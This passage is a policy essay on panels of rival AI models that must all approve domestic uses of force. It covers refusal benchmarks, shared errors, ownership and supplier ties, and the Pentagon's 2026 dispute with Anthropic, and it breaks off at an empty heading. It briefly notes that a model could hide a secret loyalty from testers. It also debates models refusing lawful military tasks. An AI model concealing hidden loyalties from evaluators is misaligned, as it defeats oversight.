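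PowerBench tested how willing 24 models from 16 American and Chinese developers were to help people gain power or take it from others. Refusal rates ranged from 1.3 per cent to 35.2 per cent. Yet every model refused least often when the request was to gain power at nobody's expense (3 per cent on average), more often when it was to reduce someone else's power (14.5 per cent), and most often when it was to take that power for oneself (24 per cent). The models also refused more often when a whole society would lose power than when one person would.

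This pattern could make two of a panel's three members redundant. If all the models ranked orders from harmless to alarming in the same way and differed only in where they began to refuse, the panel would block exactly what its strictest member blocked. But PowerBench shows a common ranking only for kinds of request, so the models might still rank individual orders differently.

Some of their quirks seem to be independent. Each model refused more often in some languages than in others, but the rankings of the eight languages by refusal rate had almost nothing in common across models. An official who found that one member was more lenient in Hindi could not count on the others being lenient too. But American and Chinese models shared other biases. Both were more willing to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side.

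*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, found that models developed in China refuse political requests substantially more often than other models do. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the country each request concerned. The Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also reluctant to help organise peaceful demonstrations *for* the government, which suggests that they react to mobilisation as well as dissent. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of this comes from government rules and how much from training data or the developers' own choices.

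These differences in political judgement help a panel only if they are relevant to the orders it will receive. A model's reluctance to discuss protests in China would not lead it to refuse an American president's order to send armed robots to a protest in Ohio. Commercial models also share some political tendencies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that ten of them were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of repressive governments as criticism of freer ones.

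Tests with military and extremist requests show a similar mixture of agreement and difference:

- *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war. Most refused more than 90 per cent, and the best more than 98 per cent, but all the prompts sought obvious violations, such as attacks on civilians.
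- In the 136 battlefield scenarios of *WARBENCH* (2026), compliance with the laws of war ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for a very small Llama model. How often a model refused did not indicate how well it obeyed the law when it took part. And no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was as severe as elsewhere.
- GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request.

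Models from different companies therefore differ most when a request is openly wrong, and an abusive official has the most reason to disguise those requests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusing explicit violations may not be a sufficient test for military AI because real conflicts include many unclear cases.

### A test with lawful and unlawful orders

Most measurements of shared error use questions with known answers, such as exam questions and sentence pairs. The studies of refusal are closer to what a panel would do, but they mostly report how often each model refuses. No one yet knows whether rival systems would approve the same unlawful order, though a fairly simple experiment could test this.

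Lawyers would write orders in matched pairs. In one pair, both orders would send armed drones into a city under the same statute, but one file would contain reports of gunmen holding the courthouse and the other would describe an unarmed crowd outside it. Another pair could keep the facts the same and change a clause of the law. The pairs would expose a system that refused every order mentioning drones, which would get a perfect score if it were tested only on unlawful orders. An order would enter the main test only if several lawyers, working separately, agreed on whether it was lawful. Orders that divided them would form a separate group.

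The collection would also need surveillance and detention orders, and hard cases, including unlawful orders written by skilled drafters who are trying to get them approved. Models may favour writing by similar models, so people should draft some of the files and various AI systems should draft the rest.

Every candidate system would judge every file several times without seeing the other systems' votes. Testers would record each system's false approvals and false refusals. For every possible panel of three, they would then calculate the share of unlawful orders that all three systems approved. Ten candidates would give 120 possible panels.

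Testing three systems on about a thousand unlawful orders would be enough to show whether they make mistakes independently or tend to make the same ones. If each system wrongly approved 10 per cent of the orders independently, about one order would get approval from all three. If their errors were as similar as those of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, between 20 and 60 would.

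A panel should also have to outperform a stricter single system. Requiring three approvals makes any group more cautious, but a developer can make one system more cautious too. Testers should adjust the best single system until it wrongly refuses as many lawful orders as the panel does, then compare how many unlawful orders each approves. They could run the same comparison with three copies of that system and with groups of three military lawyers reading the same files. If the panel did no better than the single system, the extra developers would gain vetoes without making honest mistakes less likely.

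The testers would have to keep the files secret, because developers could otherwise train their systems to pass. Even then, a good result would not be evidence against secret loyalties, because a model could hide them throughout the test.

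## Do owners, investors and suppliers tie the rivals together?

Two models could do well on such a test even though one of their developers owns part of the other. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, owns more than an eighth of Anthropic. A few large companies invest in AI developers, rent them computers and resell their models, and the same index funds hold shares in most of the publicly traded companies.

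Shared owners, investors or suppliers could affect a panel's vote by influencing a model's training, which shapes what the model judges to be lawful. Without changing that judgement, they could also make the developer less willing to let the model refuse, or affect whether the model is running when an order arrives. Economists have mostly studied common ownership, in which the same investors hold significant stakes in competing firms, but an AI developer's suppliers probably have more leverage over it.

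### Who owned what in late 2026

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its final prospectus lists Amazon's stake as 14.6 per cent and Google's as 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all. A contract limits Google's stake to 15 per cent (Fortune, 2026).

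Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI in March 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town that summarises Microsoft's quarterly filing. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI applied to list its shares that June. Because the filing is confidential, less is known about OpenAI's other shareholders. In February, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion, with $35 billion of Amazon's money subject to conditions. At the $852 billion valuation that Parameter (2026) gives for OpenAI, Nvidia's investment would be worth about 3.5 per cent of the company, and Amazon's would be worth 1.8 per cent at first and 5.9 per cent if it paid the full amount.

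Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, has small stakes in several of them. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), it agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares, less than 1 per cent of the company, at the time of the public offering. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an earlier commitment of up to $10 billion. Even if Nvidia invested all of that at Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, its two investments together would give it a little over 3 per cent. Nvidia also invested in xAI, the developer of Grok, in January 2026.

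A month later, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranks SpaceX among the leading AI competitors. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes. Google and the fund manager Fidelity together bought about a tenth of the company in 2015, and press reports put Google's share at 6 or 7 per cent before SpaceX issued new shares to pay for xAI.

### What a large minority stake can change

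No outside shareholder can order Anthropic to make Claude approve something. Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares. An unrelated buyer of Amazon's shares could vote them, but the founders could still outvote everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

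They have more influence as suppliers and distributors. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion on Google's computers by 2033 and $110 billion on Amazon's by 2036, whether or not it uses them. It made about 44 per cent of its revenue through cloud companies' online marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026. PitchBook (2026) observes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors as well as its largest commercial partners, so if either withdrew its support, Anthropic would lose a major investor and a major commercial partner. Anthropic warns investors that these overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

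Some of the pressure is built into the contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Suppose Claude refused to approve sending armed drones against protesters, and the government retaliated by telling its contractors to stop using Claude. If the lost revenue made Anthropic miss a target, Google would no longer have to pay. Anthropic's managers could foresee this before the vote, even if nobody at Google threatened them. Outsiders can't judge how close the company is to missing a target, because Anthropic blacked out the figures in the published contracts.

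A large shareholder would also have its own reasons to avoid disputes with the government. At the offer price, Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion, so a dispute that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon $16 billion on paper. Microsoft has less at stake from quarter to quarter. Its investment in OpenAI accounted for only about $0.5 billion of the $35.8 billion net income that Microsoft (2026) reported for the three months to June.

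One case suggests that a developer can resist these pressures. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request to drop two safeguards, at a time when Amazon and Google were already major shareholders. But Anthropic did not yet have public shareholders or some of its largest supply commitments.

Cloud companies also sell to the government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of AI suppliers. An official who wanted Claude to be more compliant could therefore pressure Amazon, which has other government business to lose, and rely on it to pass the demand on to Anthropic. SpaceX both develops Grok and sells to the government, so a government annoyed by a refusal from Grok could threaten the company's rocket launches.

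Google's position is different because it would gain if the government replaced Claude with Gemini. For each dollar of profit that moved from Anthropic to Google, Google would gain a dollar and lose about 13 cents through its stake in Anthropic. The stake therefore only slightly weakens Google's motive to compete with Anthropic for government work.

### The rights that came with the money

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports the staff's findings. For many of the rights in these partnerships, the staff withhold the name of the company that held them. They also take no position on whether anyone broke the law. The companies'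 evidence runs only to September 2024, so some of the partnerships' terms have probably changed.

At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of its partner's important decisions, and at least one agreement let the cloud company's executives advise the developer. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. An investor that learns early that a developer plans to tighten its model's rules on domestic force has time to argue privately against the change, though none of these ties gives it control over the model.

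The agreements could also affect the models' judgement. One company called the engineers it exchanged with its partner "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The FTC doesn't name the company or report whether it carried out the plan. Still, training on a partner's outputs is the clearest way a business tie could lead models to share errors. A panel's rules could require developers to disclose any training on one another's outputs, regardless of share ownership.

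Because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, officials refused by OpenAI could have asked Microsoft for a more compliant version with different rules. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had the rights, people, computers and data to continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared. An agreement rule would have to reserve OpenAI's seat for the model OpenAI submitted, or the government could fill it with Microsoft's version.

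### The same clouds and chips

Separately owned models may still run on the same equipment. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a market can offer several models and still depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier. Nvidia and its competitor AMD in turn both rely on outside manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips.

An ordinary breakdown affects only availability, which sharing a cloud can improve. If each cloud is out of service 0.5 per cent of the time and the panel treats a missing vote as a refusal, three systems on three independent clouds would be unable to approve anything about 1.5 per cent of the time, because any one failure blocks approval. On a single shared cloud, they would be unable to approve anything 0.5 per cent of the time. Under substitution, the official needs only one working cloud, so separate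 clouds are better for the official.

Deliberate interference is more dangerous. A dishonest technician at a shared cloud company might be able to alter two models or forge their approvals, even if both developers had done everything right. The panel's separate computers therefore need separate administrators too. This would cost little for a panel that reads a few files a day, but much more for one that checks thousands of database searches a minute, and officials would then be tempted to put everything in one large data centre.

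Even if the models run on separate machines, suppliers can still put pressure on a developer that needs chips to train its next model. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". A year's delay in delivery would not change the votes of a model already on the panel, but the developer might fall behind and lose its seat when its term ended. Fear of that could make the developer more willing to do what the supplier wants.

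Developers can reduce this risk by using several suppliers. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and Google and has also promised to buy $30 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, so no single company could easily cut it off. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's total commitments at about $800 billion. Parameter reports that OpenAI has pledged to spend $250 billion with Microsoft. Those contracts can also give a developer some power over its suppliers, since a cloud company that has built data centres for one large customer doesn't want to lose that customer.

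### Index funds and air fares

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 largest in the United States. Vanguard and BlackRock, two of the largest managers of these funds, each own roughly 5 to 10 per cent of Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Economists have worried about common ownership on this scale since Azar, Schmalz and Tecu published their airline study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018).

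The theory is that managers act in the interests of their shareholders, who may not want fierce competition if they also own the competitors. One standard way to calculate how much the managers of company A should care about the profits of company B is

weight on B = sum of (votes in A × share of B's profits) / sum of (votes in A × share of A's profits),

where both sums run over A's shareholders. Suppose a fund owns 7 per cent of each company, and A's other shareholders are all tiny and own nothing in B. The weight is then close to 1, so A's managers should value B's profits almost as much as their own. This is a surprisingly strong conclusion from a 7 per cent stake, and it depends on the assumption that nobody else has a large block of votes.

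Now suppose A has a founder with 50.1 per cent of the votes, 10 per cent of the profits and no stake in B, while the fund has 3.5 per cent of A's votes. The weight falls to about 0.05. Leading AI developers look more like this version of A. Anthropic's founders have a majority of votes on most matters, Musk has a majority at SpaceX, Alphabet's founders have just over half the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent at Meta. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors.

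Azar, Schmalz and Tecu combined weights of this kind with airlines' market shares to measure common ownership on individual US routes from 2001 to 2014. Fares rose on routes where the measure rose, and the economists estimated that common ownership made tickets 3 to 7 per cent more expensive on the average route. They also studied BlackRock's purchase of a rival fund manager in 2009, which increased common ownership for reasons that had little to do with particular routes. Again, they found higher fares where the purchase increased common ownership more.

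Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found that the correlation came from the market shares in the measure, while the ownership part contributed nothing. Market shares and fares can move together for reasons unrelated to ownership. An airline that improves its service on a route, for example, may attract more passengers and charge them more. Lewellen and Lowry (2021) challenged the use of fund-manager mergers more generally. They concluded that many effects other researchers had attributed to common ownership came from differences in how firms responded to the 2008 financial crisis. The original team has defended its findings against earlier criticism, and the dispute continues.

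Neither side studied refusals, and the airline result wouldn't predict them even if it were correct. Airlines with the same owners can all gain from higher fares, but it isn't clear what the shared owners of AI developers would want from a panel. They might prefer approval if the government threatened the whole industry, or refusal if customers would abandon any company that helped to suppress a protest.

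Common ownership might even make it easier for a developer to refuse when the government can turn to a rival instead. A fund that holds shares in two rival developers gains little when a government contract moves from one to the other, so it has less reason to encourage them to compete by complying. For now, index funds are the weakest of these ties. They do not train models or supply computers, and they have little power over a company's willingness to refuse where founders control the votes.

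### Two ratings from unrelated agencies

The European Union already has a rule that requires independent opinions from competing private firms. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages. A 2013 regulation requires anyone who wants a rating for such a *structured finance instrument* (a security that divides the risk of a pool of loans among different classes of investor) to hire at least two agencies, which must rate it independently.

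The two agencies must not belong to the same group or own shares in each other. Neither may have votes in the other or the power to appoint its directors, and nobody may sit on both boards. Under a separate article, an investor with at least 5 per cent of the capital or votes of one agency must not hold 5 per cent or more of another, or help choose its directors.

The second article has gaps. Someone who invests through a diversified fund, such as a pension fund, is exempt from the limit on capital if they have no significant influence over how the fund is run. The article also counts a 5 per cent stake in an agency's parent when deciding who is subject to the ban, but the ban itself refers only to stakes in "any other credit rating agency". Vanguard and BlackRock have each reported owning more than 5 per cent of both S&P Global and Moody's Corporation, the parents of the two largest agencies.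 They are the two parents' biggest common shareholders, and the regulation hasn't ended that overlap.

The regulation's effect on the quality of ratings is hard to isolate because many issuers already had a reason to get a second rating. In 2010, the European Central Bank had begun asking for two ratings on asset-backed securities that banks offered as collateral for loans. The regulation also asks issuers to consider hiring a small agency, but they can comply by recording that they chose not to. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still earn about nine tenths of the industry's revenue in the EU.

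Evidence from before the rule is discouraging. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) found that collateralised debt obligations, a type of complex security, defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P gave them the top rating than when only one did. The agencies had raised their ratings beyond what their own models supported when a competitor was more lenient. They were separate companies, but the same customers chose and paid them, which gave both a reason to be generous.

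The European regulation lets the issuer, who wants a good rating, choose the agencies. A panel would have the same problem if the government chose its members or let their pay depend on their votes. The equivalent for AI would be to let a president pick any three developers that didn't own shares in one another, and to let developers compete for the job.

### Which AI developers would count as independent?

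The table applies the two European tests to the developers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using the stakes known in late 2026. It treats a developer and its parent as one company, which closes the gap in the European wording.

| Pair | Does one own shares in the other? | Does anyone own at least 5 per cent of both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | None known | None known | Passes |
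| OpenAI and SpaceX | None known | None known | Passes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | None known | Amazon, if it has paid its full commitment to OpenAI | Uncertain |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | None known | Google, if it still has 5 per cent of SpaceX | Uncertain |
| Anthropic and Google | Google owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic | Not needed | Fails |
| Google and SpaceX | Google, unless it has sold its shares | Not needed | Probably fails |

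No three of these four companies are certain to pass both tests together. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would pass only if Amazon owned less than 5 per cent of OpenAI and Google owned less than 5 per cent of SpaceX. Adding Meta makes a panel easier to form, because no disclosed stake would rule out OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta under either test. Meta and Google could be on the same panel only if the rule exempted index funds, because Vanguard and BlackRock own more than 5 per cent of both. The cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so their own models could not join a panel that included either developer's.

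A panel could pass these tests and still be bad at refusing. A government that chose developers only by their shareholders might exclude Claude because of Amazon's investments and give a seat to Grok, which complied with far more of the openly authoritarian requests than Claude did in Hall's experiment. The tests also don't cover suppliers, although OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta depend heavily on Nvidia's chips. A version of the tests for AI would need to forbid contracts that make funding or supplies depend on how a model votes, and let the body that assigns seats read the passages that companies redact from public copies.

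Strict limits on ownership would be expensive. Under the European test, Gemini and Claude could be on the same panel only if Google sold all its Anthropic shares, which were worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Leaving one of the two off the panel would probably be simpler.

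## Can a government push rival developers into line?

Google and Anthropic also share a customer, the Pentagon, which may matter more to a panel than Google's stake in Anthropic. By the end of summer 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all had Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon then tried to bring the four onto the same terms, but Anthropic held out. The way officials treated Anthropic is the best available evidence of how a government might treat a panel member that refuses.

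### One set of terms for four companies

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, among other things, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For about two years, the Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security problem. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

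That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet wage autonomous war reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws don't address.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days. Two other orders also make it harder for a supplier to refuse, because they make the supplier easier to replace. Officials were to build systems whose components they could replace "at commercial velocity", and to have the newest models running within 30 days of public release.

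Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wanted all four developers on "the same baseline". OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their usual safeguards on unclassified systems, but this was a small concession because people mostly use those systems for office work. Agreement on classified systems mattered more, and Claude was the only model on them. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems too, while OpenAI and Google were less certain to agree. Executives at both shared some of Anthropic's concerns, and Google had withdrawn from a military drone project in 2018 after its engineers revolted. One person involved acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful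 way to set the tone for the other three negotiations.

### Anthropic refuses

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

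Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, though he had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a risk under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

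The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue by several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least ten times the value of the contract. The punishment could be that large because it affected Anthropic's other customers, more than a hundred of whom asked the company what the measures meant for them. A panel rule that protected only a developer's pay for sitting on the panel would therefore leave most of the developer's business exposed.

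### OpenAI's agreement and a longer list of suppliers

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safeguards, and that its engineers would stay involved. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

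OpenAI's published contract wording stops its models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's limit, this one depends partly on a policy that the Pentagon writes and could change. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit. That may be right, but if the Pentagon disagreed, OpenAI would have to win the argument against its own customer.

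In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI suppliers, and it later added an eighth, but Anthropic was not among them. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had relied on Anthropic alone for AI on its classified systems, and a senior official had conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be hugely disruptive. That dependence gave Anthropic's refusal some force, but each supplier added since then has weakened any future refusal.

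President Trump extended the policy to intelligence agencies on 5 June (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires officials to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. Officials must also speed up the purchase of advanced models from multiple vendors and end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year. The memorandum forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law, but it gives suppliers no say in whether commanders comply.

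### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law, passed in 2010, was illegal. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave uncontested evidence that it can't reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

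Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the boycott by military contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in statute. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

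On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical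 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings concern different laws, so one designation could be upheld even if the other was struck down. They are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and noted that it had accepted the same restrictions for two years. In an earlier order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court had instead said that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation.

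A panel would need protection for the refusal itself. According to Lin, the Constitution protects a company that argues with the government about how it should use AI. That protection less clearly covers a model's sealed vote against a particular order, especially if the model's developer said nothing in public. Keeping the vote secret might shield the developer from retaliation, but it could also weaken the developer's best constitutional claim.

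On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

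### The Pentagon's case

Michael's main worry was that an AI agent in military use could suddenly stop working because of a safeguard its developer had built in. "That's a risk I cannot take," he told Defense One. A milder problem had already occurred in civilian government in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix it. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed, at a December 2025 meeting, that officials call the company whenever they wanted an exception to one of its limits. If he understood them correctly, this would have been unworkable during an attack.

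Outside the government, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but accepts that Claude raises some real questions about the supplier's reliability. The objection that unelected executives shouldn't overrule an elected government applies here as it does to a panel.

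Lin's findings dispel the fear that someone at Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely, but they don't resolve Katsas's concern, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks will refuse them without any signal from its developer. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and she had a point, since developers can't always predict what their models will do.

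A well-designed panel would avoid much of the problem by separating the models that vote on an action from the models that carry it out. The panel would vote before any drones left their depot, so the software flying them could be as obedient as the Pentagon liked. The panel would not vote on battles overseas. The Pentagon could therefore have its "any lawful use" contracts and still face a check on using force at home.

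The June memorandum would be an obstacle, though perhaps not an insurmountable one. Its ban could cover a company on the panel, which would arguably have the ability to "prevent use" of the drones. If a public body ran frozen copies of the models, officials might accept that the ban didn't apply. A statute creating the panel would settle the question, because it would override a presidential memorandum.

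### One refusal among many suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. No single supplier can hold a veto if the Pentagon can replace it with another. The Pentagon has good reasons to want several suppliers, including lower prices and protection against breakdowns, but having several also discourages each of them from refusing.

Even managers who believe an order is illegal may reasonably conclude that they would do more good by keeping the contract and arguing from the inside. The agreement rule removes that reason for complying, because their refusal would stop the order.

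But requiring agreement makes each developer a more valuable target. When two of three systems have approved an order, it depends on the third. In February the Pentagon risked a public fight over contract wording for hypothetical uses, even though it had other suppliers. A president who urgently wanted the drones released would have more reason to pressure the one company blocking the release. Sealed votes would help less than they seem to, because anyone could run tests like Hall's beforehand and guess which developer's model had refused.

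Officials might also pressure all the developers at once, well before any vote. The January memo did this by prescribing the same contract wording for every supplier. Contract wording doesn't change a model's judgement, so a panel member could sign an "any lawful use" contract for its other products while its model still refused unlawful orders. The danger is greater when a government sets rules for the models themselves.

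### Rules for what models say

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. A supplier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the fault can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

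The order doesn't require a model to approve anything. A developer can largely comply by disclosing the instructions and tests it uses, and these disclosures could even help whoever chooses a panel see how the candidates differ. But "neutral" is vague, and the executive decides what it means. Hegseth's January memo bars models with ideological "tuning" and makes a benchmark for "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" during a dispute about weapons and surveillance. An official who wanted a model off the panel because it refused requests could describe its refusals the same way.

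China shows what a government can do when it licenses AI services as well as buying them. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from inciting subversion of the state. A technical standard issued in 2024 set out how to test for this. Each developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should decline, and the model must decline at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, including some about politics, and the model may decline no more than 5 per cent of them. Developers write their own questions, but the standard sets the categories.

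Pan and Xu found higher refusal rates in Chinese models, and Liu and colleagues found extra caution about China, as one would expect from such rules. These findings are the best evidence, though not proof, that a government can make rival models more alike on the subjects it cares about. A panel of Chinese models might disagree about a tax case but agree about anything involving a protest. The rules apply to public services, so a model built only for the state could be different, but a developer would probably start from the model it already had.

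American developers have more room to resist. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and keep selling to everyone else, whereas a Chinese developer that fails the test can't legally offer its chatbot to the public. If the United States licensed advanced models, the licensing body would have similar power over every member of a panel.

### When common rules are harmless

Some common rules would make a panel safer. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls would follow in January. If the auditors are good, they will make it harder for anyone to give a model a secret loyalty. Developers can all guard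 their training in the same way without weakening the panel, unless they all hire the same auditor and the auditor misses something.

One test for telling such rules from pressure to comply is whether a model could fail them by refusing an unlawful order. It couldn't fail a rule about who may enter a data centre or how quickly a company must report a theft, but it might well fail a benchmark for "objectivity", depending on who wrote the questions. The June memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable", which it defines as allowing people to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. That requirement is sensible for a drone, but it would defeat the purpose of the panel if people who worked for the president could steer its members.

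Audits are harder to distinguish from pressure when the same officials also award government contracts. A company that disagrees with the White House about an audit may also be bidding for its contracts, and both sides will know it. Auditors would be harder to use for pressure if they reported to both Congress and the executive.

### Letting a developer refuse safely

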